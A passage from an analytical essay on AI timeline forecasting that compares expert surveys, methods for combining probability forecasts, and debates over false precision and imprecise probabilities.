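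The 2023 survey's answers also fit together poorly. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, three years later than its date for machines doing every task better than people. Most readers would expect HLMI to include the ability to solve such problems, although someone could argue that they are beyond human workers too. The two forecasts also came from different respondents.

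The most plausible remaining explanations are misread instructions and question order. The survey can't separate them because everyone in the FAOL group saw the same sequence. AI Impacts could test them by giving a random half of respondents the FAOL question first and asking everyone afterwards whether they had pictured feasibility or adoption. Until then, there isn't enough evidence to interpret the 69-year gap as the time between two future events.

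### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by choosing its experts and questioning them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

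LEAP defines "expert" broadly. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its 277 expert respondents included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from think tanks. This panel covers the economic effects of AI better than a survey of conference authors does, but fewer than a quarter of its respondents were computer scientists.

Panellists also give reasons, and the institute publishes the results of each wave, so panellists can read them before answering the next. This makes the panel a loose version of Delphi. A forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022 was closer to IDEA, because participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote up the main arguments.

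The panel uses official statistics and measured benchmarks where it can, so that its questions can be judged. In the results published in November 2025, for example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%, according to Portfolio.

No such statistic exists for broad scenarios, so the institute judges forecasts about them by the panel's own future opinion. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was.

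A share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will call the events of 2030 "rapid". The average answer is 23%, though nobody sees any chance that most of the panel will say so. Now suppose every expert sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid". The average is again 23%. The published figure would therefore be the same whether the experts expected people to disagree about how to describe the world or were unsure what the world would be like. The institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the criticism.

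Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a better question from the April and May 2026 wave. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

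The definition fixes the year of comparison and the cost, which many definitions leave open. Summaries easily lose this precision, and a footnote in the same post describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder. Because the date depends on a vote, a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but expects colleagues to resist the name until 2045 should answer 2045. The institute also planned the panel as a three-year project, so the majority in 2050 is hypothetical.

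The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The median date was 2050, but only on the assumption that it happens. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

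The panel's result is also odd compared with the AI Impacts survey. The panel's AGI is much easier to achieve than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, allows some failures and can cost more than people. Yet the panel's date is later than 2042, the date AI researchers had given for HLMI more than a year earlier. The need for a commercial product and a majority vote explains some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from whom each survey asked and how.

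This question was not in any earlier wave, so the answers show no trend. The closest evidence comes from a question about AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale is ordinal, so the size of these changes means little, but both groups moved in the same direction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's next wave, which dealt with catastrophes and other harms.

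### Experts as a source of parameters

In the same wave, experts forecast a quantity that modellers use, the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling time of about 7 months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching 8 hours during 2030 implies a doubling time of 29 to 39 months.

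A few experts may have had good reasons to expect such a sudden slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered each question separately and never worked out what their answers implied together. A Sheffield facilitator would have told them the doubling time their answers implied. A modeller who used the first answer as a parameter would get a much earlier date than one who used the second.

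### Present coding uplift

Experts can disagree just as widely about the present. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff put their speedup from AI at 4x on average, while METR's experiment gave 1.04x to 1.2x. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model shows what is at stake. With his doubling time of 5 months and his threshold of 20x, counted from mid-August 2026, each value gives a different date for the Automated Coder:

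| Present uplift | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR, low end) | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2x (METR, high end) | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff) | 13 months | September 2027 |

The first two rows are a little artificial, because Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on the staff surveys. Someone who rejected those surveys would need another source for the doubling time.

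Part of the gap comes from different meanings of "uplift". Suppose an engineer's usual jobs take 40 hours a week. With AI they take 32, and she spends the other 8 on small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Her uplift is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25x on her usual jobs and 120 ÷ 40 = 3x on everything she delivered. But she would never have built those tools by hand, and if they are worth only 10 hours of her usual work, the company gets 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25x as much value. METR's method, which compares the time developers take on tasks with and without AI, comes closest to measuring uplift on usual jobs, while staff who estimate their own speedup can easily report uplift on everything they delivered.

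Uplift estimates also depend on which work they cover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research labour. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate might therefore be consistent with a report of 4x for coding alone.

The two groups were also very different. METR studied open-source developers, few of whom were AI enthusiasts, which pushes its result down. Anthropic's staff had free use of an unusually strong model, knew the tools well and worked for the company that sells them, all of which pushes the answer up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI. When one engineer supervises several AIs at once, timing one task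 at a time misses much of the benefit.

Better tools explain some of the difference, though probably less than half. If (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months, a ten-month lead in tools would raise METR's 1.2x uplift only to 1.8x.

Errors in self-reports probably explain a similar amount. In an earlier METR experiment, from 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported 4x would really be about 2.7x. Their error may have been smaller, since a large speedup is easier to notice.

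After both corrections, the high end of METR's range is 1.8x and the staff figure is 2.7x. The remaining factor of 1.5 is small enough that differences in what the figures mean and who was asked could explain it. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the corrected figures, so it is a reasonable judgement, but the corrections are too rough to confirm it.

A better survey would first specify which kind of uplift the model requires as an input. The Automated Coder's threshold depends on what AI is worth to a company that could otherwise rely on its engineers, so the estimate of current uplift should measure the same thing. The survey could ask managers how many more engineers they would have to hire to deliver equally valuable software without AI. Managers would still have to guess, but they would all be estimating the same quantity.

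## Combining estimates that may not mean the same thing

Even if managers all estimated the same kind of uplift, they would give different numbers, and a modeller who needs one value would have to combine them. Survey researchers do this when they summarize thousands of answers as one date, and forecasters do it when they merge several models. The result depends on how they combine the estimates, and no method can correct for answers that refer to different events.

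### Averages, odds and extremising

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 and another gives 60%. The most common rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = Σ w_i p_i

Here p_i is forecaster i's probability, w_i is that forecaster's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give 35%.

Another rule uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 0.11, and 60% is odds of 1.5. The rule takes the geometric mean of the odds and turns it back into a probability:

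O = Π (p_i ÷ (1 − p_i))^(w_i)

P = O ÷ (1 + O)

For these two forecasters, O is √(0.11 × 1.5) ≈ 0.41, so P is about 29%.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more weight than the ordinary average does. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to about 5.1%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons, but a fault if they were overconfident.

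An answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0% too, unless someone else answers 100%, which leaves the mean undefined. So many curves in the AI Impacts survey reach 0% or 100% that Adamczewski could use the geometric mean only after replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones. For the survey's two main milestones, the ordinary average roughly matched the geometric mean when every answer was limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers that limit harsh, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

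Extremising pushes the combined probability away from 50% by raising the odds to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 1.5, the 29% becomes 21%, and with γ = 2 it becomes 14%. People do this because forecasters may have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone who has seen one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two people saw the same flip, their combined answer should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips that both landed heads, it should be 3/4, but either averaging rule still gives 2/3. A γ of about 1.6 would correct this, and a γ of 2 would overshoot to 80%.

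Timeline forecasters mostly rely on the same evidence, including METR's reports and each other's work, so the case for extremising is weaker than it would be for people with separate sources.

The starting point is also a problem. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a rule for forecasters who have independent evidence but started from the same probability π:

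O = O_1 × O_2 × (1 − π) ÷ π

If both forecasters started from 50%, their forecasts of 10% and 60% combine to 14%. If both started from 10%, the forecasts combine to 60%, because only the second forecaster's evidence changed their estimate. People disagree about what chance of AGI by 2030 someone should start from before seeing any evidence, so someone could use the rule to justify either number.

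Research on other subjects still favours some extremising. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the ordinary average is underconfident on average. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that this average is always suboptimal when forecasts differ, because it does not add together what the forecasters know. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a rule closely related to the geometric rule, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes taking the geometric mean and then extremising as a state-of-the-art method.

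The practical successes come from forecasting tournaments, where an analyst can choose γ using hundreds of questions with known answers. No such collection exists for AGI, so the analyst would have to guess γ as well.

### Mixtures and averaged percentiles

Forecasters who give whole distributions can be combined in two directions. Averaging their probabilities at each date produces a mixture. Averaging their dates at each percentile gives

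Q(q) = Σ w_i Q_i(q)

where Q_i(q) is the date by which forecaster i gives the milestone a probability of q. Suppose forecaster A has a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and forecaster B has one centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 6 years:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival from 2035 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | Under 1% |
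| Forecaster B | 2042 | 2050 | 2058 | 20% |
| Mixture | 2028 | 2035 | 2055 | 10% |
| Averaged percentiles | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 79% |

Averaging the two forecasters' percentiles puts most of the probability in a decade that both think unlikely, and the resulting curve doesn't show that they disagree. The mixture of their distributions has two peaks, one for each forecaster. Its median is a poor summary because it falls in the dip between the peaks.

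Both methods give the same average date, 2040, but averaging percentiles always gives a distribution at least as narrow as the mixture. A narrower distribution can be an improvement. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, but that averaging the percentiles of overconfident forecasters can give a result that is too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites a 2017 study in which averaging percentiles did better than the other two rules when individual forecasts had large biases.

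Averaging percentiles makes sense when forecasters share a theory and differ only in how they measured its inputs, since their errors may partly cancel. But timeline forecasters often disagree about the theory itself, such as whether present methods can reach AGI at all. The truth may then be close to one forecast and far from the middle, which is a good reason to use a mixture.

Answers of "never" also ruin an average of dates. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Adamczewski therefore prefers the median of the individual curves, which is the same whether one takes it over probabilities or dates. He has little confidence, though, that it is better than the mean of probabilities. The median can also hide disagreement. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, respondents fell into one large group near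 0% and another near 100%, so the median depends on which group is slightly bigger.

### Weights from past performance

In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed choosing the weights by testing the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest figure. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

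calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ s_j ln(s_j ÷ p_j))

N is the number of test questions, s_j is the share of true answers in range j, p_j is the expected share, and χ² has 3 degrees of freedom. An expert's weight is proportional to this calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

On this test, the calibration score falls sharply as misses increase. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions, with their hits and misses evenly spread. An expert whose 5th-to-95th-percentile range misses the true answer 4 times scores 0.62, while one whose range misses it 10 times scores about 0.0001. The second expert could rarely make up for a difference that large by giving narrower ranges.

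The scores help only if people who are well calibrated on the test questions are also well calibrated on the real one. Questions about AI that have already resolved were mostly about things a year or two ahead, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Someone could do well on them by extending trends and still know very little about what happens once AI automates research. Test questions about elections or the weather would be even less relevant.

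A cautious forecaster might also get 20 benchmark questions wrong because of one unexpected speedup in AI, but the formula counts them as 20 separate failures.

Epoch AI used judgement to combine published timelines. Its staff estimated how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI turned these estimates into weights and warned readers not to take them too literally. The weights measure the reputation of the forecasters and their methods among the staff of one organisation.

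### Checking that the events match

Epoch AI also warned that the forecasts it combined did not all define AGI or transformative AI the same way. The weighted average still makes sense here, as it did for one forecaster with several definitions. Tammet and colleagues confirm in simulations that it is the right rule when it is unclear which reading of a question applies.

If a reader thinks two definitions of AGI are equally likely to be the intended one, 35% is a sensible combination of 10% and 60%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives 29%, lacks this justification because it treats both numbers as estimates for the same event. If they are for different events, 29% is not the probability of either, and extremising it makes the error worse.

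In a forum comment, Atkinson fitted curves to the forecasts in Epoch AI's review and combined them with the geometric mean of odds. This gave a median of 2043 for "AGI", but the forecasts used several definitions, so the date does not refer to a single event.

A simple coherence rule, of which the earlier point about AGI and superintelligence was one case, can catch many of these problems. If milestone B requires milestone A, then for every date t

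P(A by t) ≥ P(B by t)

because every future that contains B by that date also contains A. The same rule for percentiles is that A's date can never be later than B's.

The AI Impacts survey's estimates broke the rule by putting HLMI decades before full automation of labour, even though HLMI requires full automation. At least one of the two dates must be wrong as a description of what AI researchers believe, but the rule does not show which.

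Different people answered the two questions, so none of them had to be inconsistent. If everyone answers both questions consistently, and each person's answers get the same weight on both, the weighted average is consistent too. But suppose an optimist forecasts only superintelligence, giving it a 30% chance by 2035, and a sceptic forecasts only AGI, giving it a 10% chance by the same year. A table of their forecasts would make superintelligence look more likely than AGI, although neither of them believes that.

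Before combining forecasts, an analyst should group those for exactly the same milestone and use the coherence rule to set limits on the others. Suppose one person gives a 40% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything by 2032, and another gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by then. The second person must give the weaker milestone at least 25% and could give it up to 100%. The equal-weight average for the weaker milestone is therefore between 32.5% and 70%. Averaging the raw answers gives 32.5%, the lowest value the two forecasts allow.

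One follow-up question would narrow the range. If the second person thinks superintelligence would arrive by 2032 in half of the futures where the weaker milestone does, their figure for the weaker milestone is 50% and the average is 45%.

Some milestones have no such order. An AI could replace a company's programmers but be unable to assemble the model car in the Metaculus question, or the reverse, so a forecast for one sets no limit on a forecast for the other.

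Two forecasters can consider the same milestone and still estimate the probability of different events, if one assumes that nobody will slow AI down and the other allows for a slowdown. They could then give 50% and 20% despite having identical beliefs, as in the earlier example of government intervention. A careless analyst would report that they disagree and that their average estimate is 35%.

Adamczewski deliberately combines the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour because he regards them as answers to nearly the same question, and he worries that separate results let people choose the one they like. He found seven articles that cited the 2023 survey's date for either one, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Weighting the two questions equally and using the median rule, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the forecasts is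 reasonable if the gap between them comes from the wording, but it would mix two events if respondents pictured different things. The separate curves should therefore appear next to the combined one.

### Three forecasters and one question

In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests that a mixture of three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI), would be a reasonable choice. All three had answered the same question of when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. *AI Timelines*, their written dialogue comparing views, gives medians of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

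The dialogue's graphs are very rough, especially in the tails, but Ord observes that the three curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. Suppose each is a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years) with a 90th percentile 3.6 times its median. The chance of arrival within 7 years is then 71% for Kokotajlo, 27% for Cotra and 4% for Erdil. The mixture gives 34%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 25%. The mixture's median is 13 years, and its 80% interval runs from 2 to 76 years.

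The three opinions are about the same event, but they are not independent. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models based on training computation. Erdil gave a 50% chance that one such model, Davidson's, captured all or most of what mattered. He expected to end up close to Cotra's forecast if it did, and AGI to take substantially longer if it didn't. An equal mixture of the three people therefore gives computation-based models about five-sixths of the weight, compared with the half that Erdil gave Davidson's. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts should first decide how much weight each theory deserves, then combine people's forecasts within each theory.

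The organiser also invited these three because they disagreed, so they are not a fair sample of experts. A fourth guest could have moved the median by years. The forecasts are old too, and by spring 2026 Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, about 18 years earlier than his answer in the dialogue implied.

### Three anchors and one person

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project combined estimates from different methods rather than different people. It ran its model separately with time horizons, coding uplift and revenue as the anchor for the Automated Coder, then mixed the three distributions. Each forecaster chose their own weights and gave uplift the most, because its threshold is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. A mixture suits this case because all three distributions are for the same milestone and the uncertainty is about which method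 to trust.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him basically the same date "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

The agreement between the three dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The anchors only determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model is shared, so an error in its forecast of computing power would move all three dates together. One person also chose all the thresholds, and someone who has thought for years about when coding will be automated may well find a threshold plausible because it fits their expectations, even without working out the date it implies. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift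 model before he set his own uplift parameters.

Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months:

| Correlation between errors | Typical difference between two methods | Error of the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 months | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 8 months | 11 months |

When the three methods' errors are strongly correlated, their estimates agree more closely, but the average is hardly better than one estimate alone. We should therefore expect close agreement if the same person's intuition is behind all three.

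Kokotajlo thought a fourth method also converged with the others. The group estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, nearly a year before the date from his simple uplift model. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028, much closer to that date, but 60% is below the group's own range. A fairer test of convergence would have a different person choose the parameters for each anchor without seeing anyone else's results.

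### Adjusting the result by judgement

Each forecaster then adjusts the combined output to get an all-things-considered forecast. These are some of the changes for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | Model | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median late 2030 | Median mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median 2029 | Median 2030, with more chance of very early and very late dates |
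| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030 | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Nearly 90% by January 2035 | 80% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Mixture of three anchors | One month earlier and slightly more confident |

Halstead gave no formula, but his cuts are equivalent to a mixture that gives the model 80% of the weight and a slower alternative 20%, where the alternative has a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Writing them this way lets people debate what would make AI progress that slow and whether 20% is the right weight for it. The cuts are also the reverse of extremising, because they push the probability back towards 50%, which makes sense when all the simulations may share the same mistake.

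Lifland lengthened his forecast partly because doing so seemed to have worked before. The *AI 2027* model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he had said 2030, and in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* he judged that 2030 looked more accurate. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he could only check an old forecast against a newer one. In the AI Futures Project's next update, a few months later, he and Kokotajlo each moved their forecasts roughly a year and a half earlier, which cancelled most of Lifland's adjustment.

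In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was at most five years away. He relied mostly on the model instead, then added a year out of caution. A colleague at the AI Futures Project called the biggest difference between their adjustments "pure vibes-level", because Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating from coding agents led to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

The forecasters also borrow from each other, as Kokotajlo did when he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time for uplift. An equal average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts would therefore count part of Lifland's opinion twice. To avoid this, each forecaster could publish one figure from before they heard their colleagues' views and another from after, and an analyst could combine the earlier figures.

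## Whether the numbers claim too much or too little

A forecaster may publish a median date to the nearest month for an event that has never happened. Critics who call this false precision may mean that the interval is too narrow, that the charts and code suggest more rigour than the inputs have, or that the evidence is too weak to justify any single probability. Doubling the width of every interval would address only the first complaint.

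### Intervals that are too narrow

titotal thinks that even the "massive blobs of uncertainty" in the *AI 2027* charts severely understate how little anyone knows. The spread of simulated dates leaves out any error in the equations themselves.

The AI Futures Project's record supports this. In 2025, new equations and inputs moved its forecast date for the superhuman coder by about five years. In August 2026, its model, run with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup that the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

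The best reply is that forecasters already use their judgement to widen the ranges their models produce. Lifland's adjusted 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was 2085 in December 2025, and so wide a forecast is hard to call falsely precise. But his adjustment moved probability towards later dates, and the surprise in November 2026 came from fast progress. An interval can cover 60 years and still start too late, and errors at the early end leave people the least time to prepare.

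### More rigour than the inputs have

titotal expects a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. In titotal's view the *AI 2027* timeline model had neither. Yet it came with research appendices, a codebase and impressive charts, and it supported a story whose website drew almost a million visitors within weeks. titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to presenting them as rigorous research, and above all to people making life decisions because of them.

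The story's detail adds to the problem. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones let people work through a specific possibility. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. A reader can still easily find the detailed version more convincing because it is easier to picture.

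The modellers answer that they never asked anyone to trust the model completely. They compare the scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help officers prepare even though no real war would follow the script. They also published their code, which let titotal find the mistakes, and paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for their criticisms. Someone who says only "AGI is probably ten years away" may be relying on worse guesses that nobody can check.

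This is a good defence of publishing the model, but not of every way of displaying it. The best-known chart did not show a curve from the model, so even readers who studied it carefully misunderstood what the modellers had assumed.

Experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) suggest that precise numbers are riskier for the people who make forecasts than for those who read them. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when the participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate.

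### No probability worth stating

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that there are only a few ways to convince a sceptic of such a number, and that all of them fail.

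A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers from the same city, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can also use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics. No comparable theory covers AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimates based on the brain's computation as an example of forecasts that rest on much shakier assumptions.

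That leaves the forecaster's track record, which can provide very little evidence of how well they forecast rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

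Without theory or data, estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Timeline forecasts are easier to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast benchmark scores and economic effects, because such events are common enough for a track record to be informative. The argument about rare events is also weak against a probability of 30% or 50%. They object instead that the concept of AGI is too vague. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that definition was too weak to matter for policy.

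Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that "forecasters said 10%" is not one. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own view that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it does not establish how likely the event is. It also does not apply to private choices, for which they agree that forecasts may help.

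### A set of probabilities instead of one

Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support a single distribution can use the set of all distributions consistent with the evidence, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. In the simplified example with Lifland's ten-year threshold, only the superexponential curve reached the threshold within five years, so the chance of arrival by then was the weight on that curve. A forecaster who sees no reason to prefer any weight between 30% and 60% can report the whole range, which is more candid than choosing 45% because it is in the middle.

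The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that such sets of probabilities lead to bad choices. His example used a pair of bets, which can be recast as projects. Suppose a foundation's probabilities for AGI by 2035 run from 20% to 70%. Project A gains 15 units of value if AGI comes after 2035 and loses 10 if it comes sooner. Project B gains 15 if AGI comes by 2035 and loses 10 if it comes later.

| Chance of AGI by 2035 | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Value of both together |
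|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| 50% | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 70% | −2.5 | +7.5 | +5 |

A common rule for imprecise probabilities lets the foundation decline a project if any distribution in the set gives it a negative expected value. The foundation could then decline A in the spring and B in the autumn, giving up the certain gain of 5 from accepting both. Nobody with a single probability would decline both, because A is worth accepting at any probability below 60% and B at any probability above 40%.

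One reply is that the foundation should consider the projects together, but if it has already declined A, it would need a reason to accept B. Elga objects that the earlier refusal is a strange reason, because it changes neither the foundation's evidence about AGI nor what B would pay.

A stricter rule, which picks the plan with the best worst case, does accept both projects if the foundation knows that both offers are coming. But this rule judges each plan only by the least favourable distribution in the set, so adding one extreme opinion can reverse the choice. The limits of the set are also hard to defend, because anyone who doubts that 45% is the right number can ask why the range stops at 30% and 60%.

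Despite Elga's argument, the range can still be useful as a description of the evidence. The foundation can check whether it would make the same decision throughout the range. If so, it doesn't need a single number. If not, it needs a further rule, and the simplest available is to put weights on the distributions.

### Acting without a number

The AI Futures Project's general answer to its critics is that people who refuse to model timelines still act on an unexamined intuition about them. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. That person might estimate a 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation and makes them regret going, and decide that the risk is acceptable. Someone who instead ignores AGI as too speculative is acting as if it were far away, while avoiding all expensive commitments because the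 future is uncertain amounts to acting as if it might be close.

The example shows why a number helps, but Lifland picks the wrong one. He assumes that a student who graduates before AGI arrives would still be glad to have gone, although a degree takes years to pay for itself. Suppose a student starts in September 2026, graduates in mid-2029 and needs five more years to recover the cost. Kokotajlo's spring forecast put the chance of AI that matches top experts at 28% by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033. The student would not break even until 2034, so if such an AI ended the demand for new lawyers, the student would probably lose money by going. Under Ord's later dates, the student would probably recover the cost.

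titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and avoiding anything that would "blow up in your face" if the forecast is wrong. This is sound advice about spending one's retirement savings, and it requires no forecast. It gives less help where every option has a serious cost. A person who wants to influence AI policy before an early AGI might join the present government at once, while someone with 30 years to spare might do better to build expertise first. A plan halfway between the two could fail in both cases.

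"Extreme uncertainty" can also describe very different beliefs. Lifland points out that it could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, which makes the chance within ten years only 1%. It could also mean giving some weight to the executives who expect AGI very soon, which makes the chance within ten years much higher. People who hold these two views would act very differently.

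Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios. They want governments to prepare for early AGI as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They also propose triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Planning this way avoids a long argument about whether the chance is 20% or 30%. But an agency still has to choose which scenarios to prepare for and how much to spend on each. Dividing its budget equally between an early, a middling and a late AGI implicitly gives the three scenarios equal weight.

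### What rounding loses

A forecaster could compromise by using words such as "likely". The US National Intelligence Council once defended this practice by saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in 1961, American military chiefs privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

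Friedman and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to match the scales that intelligence analysts use, from seven verbal categories down to two. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the judgements of the most accurate forecasters in particular.

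The size of the loss depends on how far the rounding moves the number. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the average penalty for the error is

(p − q)²

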